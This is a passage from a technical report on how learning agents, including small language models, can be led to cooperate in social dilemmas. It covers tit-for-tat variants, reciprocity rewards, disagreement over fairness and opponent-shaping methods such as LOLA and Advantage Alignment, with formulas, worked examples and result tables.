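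In the running game, the partner gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. If its loss from the punishment has to be more than three times its gain, the punishment lasts two rounds. Against a partner that always defects, the agent would get 0 in one round out of three and 1 in the other two. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested making each punishment longer than the last to reduce the agent's loss.

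The table shows their results for Coins. The second column gives an agent's payoff against a defector, minus the payoff a defector gets against another defector. The third gives what a partner gains by always cooperating with the agent instead of always defecting.

| Strategy | Payoff with its own kind | Relative payoff against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
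| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it compared actions. Two cooperative agents trained separately may take different but equally good routes to a coin, and grim trigger treated the first such difference as a defection and defected from then on. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat compares the value of actions, so a harmless detour does not count as a defection.

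Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners in Coins. The learners learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with one that used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and both agents earned more as a result. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this test in their second game, a version of Pong, because training was unstable.

### Judging a partner by results alone

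Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to see its partner's actions and predict what they are worth to the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed an agent that looks only at its own rewards. Let ρ_CC be its long-run average reward when both agents cooperate, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above

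*T* = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

and otherwise plays its selfish policy. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

In the running game, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so with α = 0.1 the threshold is 2.7. After 10 rounds of mutual cooperation, two defections in a row bring the agent's average payoff below the threshold. After 1,000 such rounds, it takes 112 defections in a row. A partner can also defect in just under a tenth of all rounds without ever pushing the average below the threshold, and so earn almost 3.1 per round instead of 3. A smaller α reduces this gain but makes bad luck more likely to trigger a punishment.

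Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both agents end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below *T*, the partner gets no more than it would under mutual defection. A partner that has caused a punishment can end it sooner by giving the agent extra reward. However, two agents that both use the rule may never return to cooperation. If both averages fall below 2.7 in the running game, both agents defect and get 1 per round, so neither average can recover.

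The guarantees also require that long-run averages don't depend on how the game started. Commons Harvest breaks this condition because stripped patches never recover. In games where cooperation takes many steps to produce rewards, switching often between cooperating and defecting could leave both plans unfinished. Peysakhovich and Lerer address this with a lower threshold for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation.

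The rule was tested in Fishery, a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1. If an agent leaves it alone, it swims across, matures, and is then worth 3 to the other agent. To set the threshold for each moment of a game, the agent simulated many games with a cooperative partner and many with a defector. It used a low percentile of the results with the cooperative partner, so that ordinary bad luck would not count as evidence of defection. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully, without seeing what their partners did.

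The method can fail by chance in a game of limited length. In the Pong game, a player that scores gets 1 and the other loses 2, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball gently back and forth. A partner of the reward-based agent gained 3.3 more by cooperating than by defecting, and a partner of approximate Markov tit-for-tat gained 2.6 more. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the loss of 2 with a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, which has the same average. In games of 1,000 steps, partners of the reward-based agent now gained 5.7 more by defecting, because the losses that would have revealed their defection were too rare. Partners of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which judges actions by their expected effects, still gained 2.5 more by cooperating.

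### Partners that are still learning

Both of these agents fix their cooperative policy before they meet a partner. If agents keep learning after deployment, their cooperative policy changes, and a partner may fail to cooperate because it is still learning how. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, therefore ask whether the partner is learning to cooperate. They treat the principals as players who each submit a learning algorithm, and look for algorithms that no principal would gain by replacing.

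Learning tit-for-tat starts from a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for everyone. The simplest example is the sum of payoffs. Each agent learns the policies that maximise this function and punishes a partner that isn't doing the same. In the experiments, a punishment lasted one episode of 20 steps, during which the agent tried to minimise its partner's reward. The agent also announced the punishment so that its partner wouldn't mistake it for a defection.

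The agent detects defection by comparing two models of its partner's recent actions. In the first, the partner is learning to maximise welfare and sometimes explores at random. The second is a flexible model that can imitate any behaviour. The agent resamples its records many times to see how much the comparison could vary by chance. With a cutoff of 0.95, it punishes only if the flexible model fits better in at least about 95 per cent of the resamples. A cutoff of 0.55 makes it much quicker to punish.

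Clifton and Riché used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Over the first 4,000 steps, two agents with the cautious cutoff averaged −1.11 each, while two with the quick one averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they punished each other by mistake more often. But caution also left room for cheating. An exploiter that simulated the cautious test, and defected whenever it expected to pass, got −0.98 and left the cautious agent with −1.41. Against the quick agent, the same exploiter misjudged the test and got −1.81. (Each figure is an average of ten runs with a standard error of up to 0.1.)

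A principal's best cutoff therefore depends on what the other principal will deploy. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculated for these payoffs, both principals choose at random between two agents, and the second principal deploys an exploiter 12 per cent of the time. Exploitation was temporary, though, and in longer runs learning tit-for-tat reached mutual cooperation with every exploiter and every version of itself. When it met an ordinary selfish learner, its punishments were effective but left both agents with low payoffs.

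### Rewarding reciprocity directly

The agents described so far follow a switching rule that a designer wrote. A designer can also put reciprocity into the reward and let the agent learn how to practise it. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents alongside "imitators", whose reward includes the term

−(own niceness − partner's niceness)²

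The niceness of an action is the amount by which it raises the other agent's expected future reward. An agent's niceness is the running total for its past actions, with older ones counting less. The imitator learns to estimate these effects from its own rewards. In Coins, its estimate was −0.35 when a partner took the wrong coin and about zero when the partner took the right one.

One selfish agent and four imitators collected far more apples in Clean Up than five selfish agents did. The selfish agent occasionally set out to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. Groups with imitators also harvested more sustainably in Harvest. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the imitators with copies of the selfish agent and continued training, cleaning soon declined, so the agent had cooperated only because others responded to it. Agents that copied their partner's actions without matching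 its niceness did no better than selfish agents.

The squared term is also at its best when both agents are equally nasty. It penalises an imitator for being nicer than its partner as much as for being less nice, so another agent has to cooperate first. The method also applies estimates learned from the partner's actions to the imitator's own, which works only if the two agents have the same options and payoffs. In Coins, imitators cooperated less reliably than approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to tit-for-tat's sharp switches between two policies, which make it clearer to a learner what it is being punished for.

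Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave the agent a running account of favours and injuries. An action's influence is the difference between the other agent's expected return after that action and its expected return averaged over what the agent usually does. After each step, the account changes by the partner's influence on the agent minus the agent's influence on the partner. The agent then receives a bonus:

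bonus = account before the step × agent's influence on its partner

Suppose both agents in the running game usually cooperate half the time, and count only immediate payoffs. Cooperating then has an influence of +1.5, and defecting has an influence of −1.5. If the agent cooperates while its partner defects, the account falls to −3. In the next round, the agent's bonus is 4.5 for defecting and −4.5 for cooperating. If it then defects while its partner cooperates, the account returns to zero.

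In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner was paired with one of these agents, the learner got −1.06 and the agent −1.03. In Coins, the agents also taught ordinary learners to prefer coins of their own colour. Unlike the methods in the next section, these agents did not model their partners' learning rules, but they needed to see their partners' rewards.

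The cooperation wasn't always steady. When the account is at zero, the bonus disappears and the agent again has the usual incentive to defect. A partner that cooperates predictably also stops earning credit, because its cooperation no longer exceeds expectations. In one version of the experiment, the agent began to exploit such a partner, cooperated again once the partner defected more, and then repeated the cycle. Zhou and colleagues chose the weight of the bonus by hand and acknowledged that it might not give the best balance.

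### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that never sees its partner's rewards. It estimates them by imagining itself in the partner's place. Let *Q*(*a*, *b*) be the agent's estimate of its own long-run reward when it plays *a* and its partner plays *b*, and let *b̂*(*a*) be its prediction of how the partner will respond to *a*. (The full formula also includes the state of the game.) The agent learns a cooperative policy from

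*Q*ᶜ(*a*, *b*) = *Q*(*a*, *b*) + α · *Q*(*b̂*(*a*), *a*)

and a hostile policy from the same formula with a minus sign. The last term reverses the roles, so it estimates what the partner gets.

With the running game's payoffs and α = 1, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates with everyone, like an agent trained on the sum of rewards, and selfish partners can exploit both.

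A switching rule limits the exploitation. After each step, the agent compares the value it received with the value it would have expected if its partner had followed the same cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to a tally, which can't go below zero. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the tally and cooperates again. If only immediate payoffs count, each defection in the running game adds 3, so a threshold of 5 would allow one defection and punish the second.

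Morri and colleagues paired the agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient learner, in repeated versions of three games. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example. The table shows the sum of both agents' average rewards at the end of training. In the last column, both agents were still learning when they met.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with the cooperative policy only | PPO with the switching agent |
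|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

Without switching, the cooperative agent got 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and PPO got 3.7. With switching, PPO learned to cooperate almost all the time, whereas two PPO agents playing each other always ended up defecting.

The result was different in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where agents can also zap each other. Total reward was 14 with two PPO agents, 18 when the purely cooperative agent replaced one of them, and 16 when the switching agent did. These differences are small compared with the variation across the five runs. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative one did. Zapping a partner keeps it from cleaning the river, so punishment works poorly when the agents' main difficulty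 is dividing the work.

Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish. The role reversal also assumes that the partner wants roughly what the agent would want in its position. It still worked when the players' payoffs differed in size, but in those tests the players agreed on which outcome counted as cooperation.

### When the agents disagree about what is fair

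*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied games with several cooperative outcomes that favour different players. Suppose two firms' agents must agree on a data format and get nothing if they choose differently. The payoffs in the paper's main example are as follows, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Second firm chooses A | Second firm chooses B |
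|---|---|---|
| First firm chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First firm chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Format A gives the higher sum, 5 instead of 4. Format B gives the worse-off firm more, since both firms get 2. Choosing between the formats with a coin toss that both firms can see gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their average payoffs. Each choice follows from a reasonable welfare function, and none is clearly defection.

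If the first firm trains its agent to maximise the sum of the payoffs and the second trains its agent to maximise the lower payoff, one plays A, the other plays B, and both get 0. Each sees the other depart from the plan it considers fair. The first agent can punish the second most harshly by continuing to play A, and the second can punish the first most harshly by continuing to play B, so two unforgiving agents would get 0 forever. Stastny and colleagues proved that this can happen in a broad class of repeated games. Reversing roles wouldn't help either, because with α = 1, the first firm's agent would value agreement on A at 4 + 4 = 8 and on B at 4, while the second's would value them at 2 and 4.

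They tested the problem in a version of Coins where the most valuable coins require both agents to step on them together, but benefit one agent more. The agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat with either the sum of rewards or a formula that penalised inequality. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either formula, pairs that shared a formula scored 0.82 or 0.95. One of the two mixed pairings scored 0.12 and the other 0.92, probably because disagreement does harm only when each agent's formula favours that agent. In that case, the agent that gains less takes an extra coin to reduce the inequality, and the other punishes it for defecting.

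Stastny and colleagues' remedy gives an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. When one agent in the worst pairing accepted both welfare functions, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent accepted both. In the repeated format game, coordination failed only if the two agents' sets did not overlap.

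A stubborn partner can take advantage of a flexible agent. If the first firm's agent accepts either format and the second's accepts only B, they settle on B and the first firm gets 2 instead of 4. The principals' choice is as follows, ignoring the rounds the agents spend reaching agreement.

| | Second firm flexible | Second firm insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
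| First firm insists on A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each principal wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. More sophisticated agents can't remove the conflict. Stastny and colleagues proved that if each agent's policy belongs to an equilibrium that maximises its own welfare function, neither player can get more when the two policies meet than it would in whichever of the two equilibria is worse for it. Here the first firm can get at most 2 and the second at most 1. An agent that always reaches an efficient agreement with both kinds of partner must therefore be exploitable.

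The principals can avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before they deploy their agents, which Clifton and Riché describe as the ideal case. Agreement is easier when the game is symmetric, because every impartial welfare function then ranks the same fair coin toss highest. In other games, impartiality at least rules out some demands. If two firms could receive payoffs of either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would rank the second outcome higher, so an agent can refuse it without rejecting a reasonable view of fairness. Even after agreeing on a welfare function, a principal could misstate its payoffs to get a better share.

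## Objectives that count how the other agent will learn

Agents that use tit-for-tat respond to what a partner has already done. If the partner is also a learner, an agent can consider what the partner will learn from their encounter and use its own behaviour to teach the partner to cooperate. Researchers call this opponent shaping. A shaping agent can be entirely selfish. It maximises the payoff it will get after its partner has learned, whereas an independent learner maximises its payoff against the partner as it is now.

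### One anticipated learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the agents' expected rewards. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

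where Δθ₂ is its partner's next learning step. If the partner is an independent learner with step size η, then

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂. This step depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour affects what is profitable for its partner. For a small step,

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂*V*₁

Foerster and colleagues took the slope of this with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂*V*₁ as fixed. With δ as the agent's own step size, the update is

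change in θ₁ = δ [∇₁*V*₁ + η (∇₂*V*₁) · (∇₁∇₂*V*₂)]

The first term is the ordinary update, which raises the agent's reward against the partner's present behaviour. The second multiplies what the agent would gain from a shift in its partner's behaviour by how far the agent can redirect its partner's learning. (Some methods use the same differentiation to learn payments to other agents.)

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma used as the running example, the second term is zero because the partner's slope is −1 whatever the agent does. The agent can't change what its partner learns, so a LOLA agent defects like any other learner. Shaping the partner's learning requires repeated play and memory of earlier rounds.

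Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p* after its partner has cooperated and *q* after its partner has defected. To keep the example simple, let the partner cooperate with probability *y* regardless of the past. In the long run, the slope of the partner's payoff with respect to *y* is

3(*p* − *q*) − 1

If all three probabilities start at 1/2, an independent learner in the agent's place has a slope of −0.5 for both *p* and *q*, so it cooperates less in every case. With η = 0.1, LOLA's second term adds 0.9 to the slope for *p* and subtracts 0.9 from the slope for *q*. The agent therefore raises *p* and lowers *q*, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1/3, the partner's slope is positive, so the partner learns to cooperate.

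If both agents use LOLA, each makes its cooperation conditional on the other's to influence it, so each faces a partner that responds to cooperation. When that response is stronger than 1/3, cooperating more raises an agent's payoff even without looking ahead, and cutting back to exploit the partner lowers it. Two selfish agents can thus reach tit-for-tat without trusting each other.

Foerster and colleagues tested this with agents that remembered one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent. Independent learners averaged −1.98 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 21 per cent. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled play, their average fell to −1.17 and their probability of playing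 tit-for-tat to 66 per cent.

### The same rule against an independent learner

A LOLA agent has less reason to be generous when its partner doesn't shape it in return. In the simplified example above, as the partner learns to cooperate, the agent starts to lower *p* again. It settles at *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 0, with the partner cooperating 80 per cent of the time. The agent then averages 3.13 and the partner 1, no more than under mutual defection. In this kind of strategy, which game theorists call extortion, the agent rewards cooperation just enough to keep the partner cooperating and takes the rest of the gain.

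The exploitation in Foerster and colleagues' experiments was milder. A LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against an independent learner, which got −1.54, still better than the −1.99 each that two independent learners got. Two LOLA agents did best, at −1.04 each. A principal would therefore gain by switching to LOLA whether or not the other principal used it. Looking one level further ahead brought no advantage, since an agent that anticipated a LOLA step by its partner got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 from using LOLA itself. Foerster and colleagues warned that a broader search might still find ways to exploit LOLA.

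### What LOLA assumes, and how later methods changed it

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a rival principal is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues instead fitted a model of the partner to its observed actions. In the Coins game, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. With fitted models, this fell to about 60 per cent. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

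LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) explains that each agent then acts as if it could steer the other without having to adapt to being steered itself. LOLA can also push agents away from outcomes that should be stable. A wrong guess about the partner's learning rate can also prevent cooperation. In the simplified example, the agent raises *p* at the start only if η is above 1/18, so an agent that assumes a slower partner learns to defect.

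Several methods fix these faults while keeping the basic calculation. One described in *LOQA* (2024) blends LOLA with a more stable update that has convergence guarantees. *COLA* searches for updates that remain consistent when both agents shape each other. According to *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes the result independent of how a policy is written as parameters. But LOLA and its close relatives look only a step or so ahead. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

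A different approach treats a partner's whole learning history as one long game. In M-FOS, each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. The partner updates its own policy between episodes, and the agent's score is its total reward over all of them. The agent can therefore accept losses in early episodes to teach its partner something that raises its own reward later. A successor, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

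*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an update for this long game that is correct on average and needs no second derivatives. The agents don't need to know their partner's learning rule, because they read long records of past play that contain evidence of how the partner has been learning.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds what the agent expected before acting. Policy-gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step *t* with

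*A*\*ₜ = *A*¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*¹ₖ) · *A*²ₜ

where the sum covers all earlier steps *k*. Here *A*¹ is the agent's own advantage, *A*² is its partner's, γ discounts older steps, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The derivation assumes that the partner seeks its own return and tends to choose actions with higher expected returns.

This example uses the running Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 and counts only immediate payoffs. If both agents cooperate half the time, each expects 2 per round. If the agent cooperated last round and its partner defected, the agent's advantage was 0 − 2 = −2, and the factor that multiplies *A*²ₜ is 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) = −1.62. If the partner cooperates this round, the possible updates are as follows.

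| Agent's action now | Own advantage | Partner's advantage | Reweighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| Defect | 2 | −2 | 2 + 3.24 = 5.24 |

Training therefore makes the agent more likely to retaliate. If both agents had cooperated last round, the factor would be +0.81. Cooperating would then score 1.81 and defecting 0.38, even though the agent's own advantage is still higher for defecting.

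The rule works like altruism with a weight that depends on how well the agent has recently done. After mutual cooperation the weight is above 1/3, the point at which an altruist starts to cooperate in this game, and after a betrayal it is negative. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's second term has a similar form, as a product of the two agents' advantages.

They also proved that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but it also means the term does not move two agents that always defect towards cooperation. Piche and colleagues found that when β is large, agents could raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

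In Duque and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coins, they cooperated with each other and resisted constant defectors. The hardest test was Commons Harvest, where five copies of the agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained reference agent scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63, while no other method exceeded 0.94. That agent was chosen as the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

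In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma result. The original code for that experiment was not public, so they rebuilt the method, and none of their six runs passed. *LOQA*, an earlier method from the same line of work, passed in one of three runs with its published settings and in none with its released code. This is a reason for caution about the small-network results, although implementation differences could explain the failures.

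When there are more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sums the shaping term over all the other agents. The sum of past advantages is the same for each of them, so the formula doesn't distinguish the agent that caused a loss from those that did not. One persistent free rider could lead an agent to act against the whole group.

### A language model that shapes another

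In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the long-game approach to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, which played five episodes of 20 rounds in each trial. One copy, an independent learner, updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's actions and how often each outcome had occurred earlier in the trial, so it could infer how its partner was changing.

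The table shows average rewards per round after training. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt have the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
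| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its partner almost always cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly towards zero. The result was similar whether the partner began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner extra information about past outcomes, both agents still ended up defecting, so the shaper's longer objective mattered more than its richer prompt.

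The partner would have got at least 1 by always defecting, so a payoff of 0.10 means it hadn't learned even to do that. A regret-minimising agent would avoid such a low payoff, because it ends up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its partner does. A shaper could then average at most 1 in the long run, but it also couldn't teach the agent to cooperate.

Shaping helped both agents when the shaper could get its best outcome only if both benefited. In the Stag Hunt, two independent learners both ended up choosing hare in 90 per cent of runs, but when one agent was a shaper, both learned to choose stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained cooperation only after raising the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The partner kept its ordinary payoffs and still learned to cooperate. The higher reward gave the shaper the same objective as the matcher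 described earlier, which prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs. This moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. The matcher's objective is therefore a better shaping goal than plain altruism for a principal that wants mutual cooperation with a selfish learner. The evidence comes from one small model that could only output an action, and the agents could not negotiate.

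### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues had found that agents came to defect under ordinary training, and they used Advantage Alignment to counter this. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, with eight random seeds in each of three games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Both can see whether each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each of them, and both do best if items go to whoever values them more. Each agent played about half of its training games against its own current version and the rest against an earlier one.

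In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector, they lost only the first round. The next table shows the rewards per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the "selfish" and "cooperative" agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the selfish agents were models trained on their own reward, and the cooperative agents were models trained on the sum of rewards.

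| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two selfish agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative with selfish | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

In these results, Advantage Alignment agents do well on all three of the Cooperative AI Foundation's tests. Pairs of them earn far more than selfish pairs. A principal that switched to a selfish agent would reduce its reward from 109.8 to 86.5 in one game and from 41.6 to 30.0 in the other. An Advantage Alignment agent paired with a selfish agent would earn almost as much as selfish agents earn with each other. However, Advantage Alignment agents do take advantage of unconditional cooperators.

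Fixed opponents are a limited test, so Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish learners against already trained Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. The learners failed to exploit these agents and learned to cooperate with them, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was exploitable in the same test. Telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

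Removing the shaping term brought back selfish play in every run. Without the earlier versions as opponents, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to 82.7, and without a method for reducing noise in the advantages, agents in Trust-and-Split reached only 27.0.

Training ended in selfish play for about two seeds in eight. When Piche and colleagues tried the Trust-and-Split settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed output. They hadn't tuned the settings for that model.

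Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training. Here the partners were versions of the agent itself, so the designer already had their rewards and did not need information that rival principals would withhold. The trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see. A principal could therefore train such an agent privately and deploy it with unfamiliar agents, provided that their payoffs resemble those in training.

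### Cooperation through adaptation within a game

Some agents adapt to their partners without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A model can infer from a game's history what kind of partner it has and adjust its play. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this can lead selfish agents to cooperate without any explicit shaping term.

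Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to play Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds, with each agent learning only from its own rewards. Half the games were against another learning agent. The rest were against randomly chosen fixed strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. The agents had to infer from play which partner they had. Under both learning methods tested, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

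Cooperation disappeared if the agents trained only against each other or if they received a description of their partner at the start of each game. In either case, they had no need to find out who they were playing, and so no reason to learn to adapt.

To explain the result, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages, following an account by Meulemans and colleagues. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify each one and play the best response to it. When they then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

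Extortion can turn into cooperation because an extortioner has to respond to its partner's cooperation. In the running game, its own cooperation must rise by more than 1/3 for each extra unit it receives, or a selfish partner would do better to defect. When two extortioners meet, each therefore has a partner that rewards extra cooperation. In some runs with one of the two learning methods, however, pairs of extortioners later fell back into mutual defection.

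### When shaping ends in mutual cooperation

The main objection to shaping is that a selfish agent can use it to extract concessions from a partner that learns naively, and the experiments confirm this. They also show that two shapers can reach mutual cooperation, but Lee and colleagues' tournament suggests that this depends heavily on which agents the shapers encountered in training.

Lee and colleagues developed DUOS, an agent whose learning rule was itself learned through training. At deployment it needs only its own payoff matrix and the record of play. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5. The table shows the average reward of the method in each row against the partner in each column, over 50 matches of 20 rounds. The LOLA agents used fitted models of their partners.

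| | Independent learner | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.88 | | 1.42 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.35 | | 1.92 | 2.13 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 1.53 | 1.77 | | 2.76 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 2.93 |
| Independent learner | | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | 0.90 |

All four methods earned the most when playing against independent learners. By the end of its matches with DUOS, the independent learner was cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds, while DUOS was cooperating in 16 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14 per cent of rounds, so DUOS got its partner to cooperate by changing its own behaviour as the partner learned.

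Different shaping methods mostly did badly against each other, with rewards far below 3. They did even worse in Chicken, where M-FOS and SHAPER both drove straight ahead and averaged 0.06 and 0.26, although each would have got 3 if both had swerved. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against independent learners. A version of M-FOS that trained increasingly against another M-FOS agent reached 2.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

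DUOS cooperated with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs, but selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Self-play made up 40 per cent of its initial training, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave both copies a shared objective by scoring them on the average of their two rewards.

A principal that deploys an independent learner among shapers risks earning no more than it would from mutual defection. One defence is to give the agent a policy that already reciprocates and stop it from learning after deployment, as Piche and colleagues did. Freezing the parameters alone isn't enough. The agent that Weis and colleagues froze could still be extorted because it adapted to its partner within each game. A language model that adapts during a negotiation could have the same weakness.

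## Payments and contracts that change what agents are rewarded for

A regulator, a platform or a rival principal usually can't edit someone else's agent. But a learning agent responds to its rewards wherever they come from, so anyone who can add to or subtract from those rewards can change what it learns.

### A payment, a fine and a contract

In the report's running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. An incentive to cooperate that is slightly greater than 1 therefore makes cooperation the dominant strategy. The three methods below each provide an incentive of 1.1.

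- Payment: an outsider pays 1.1 to each agent that cooperates.
- Fine: an outsider collects 1.1 from each agent that defects.
- Contract: an agent that defects against a cooperator pays 1.1 to that cooperator.

The table shows an agent's reward under each scheme.

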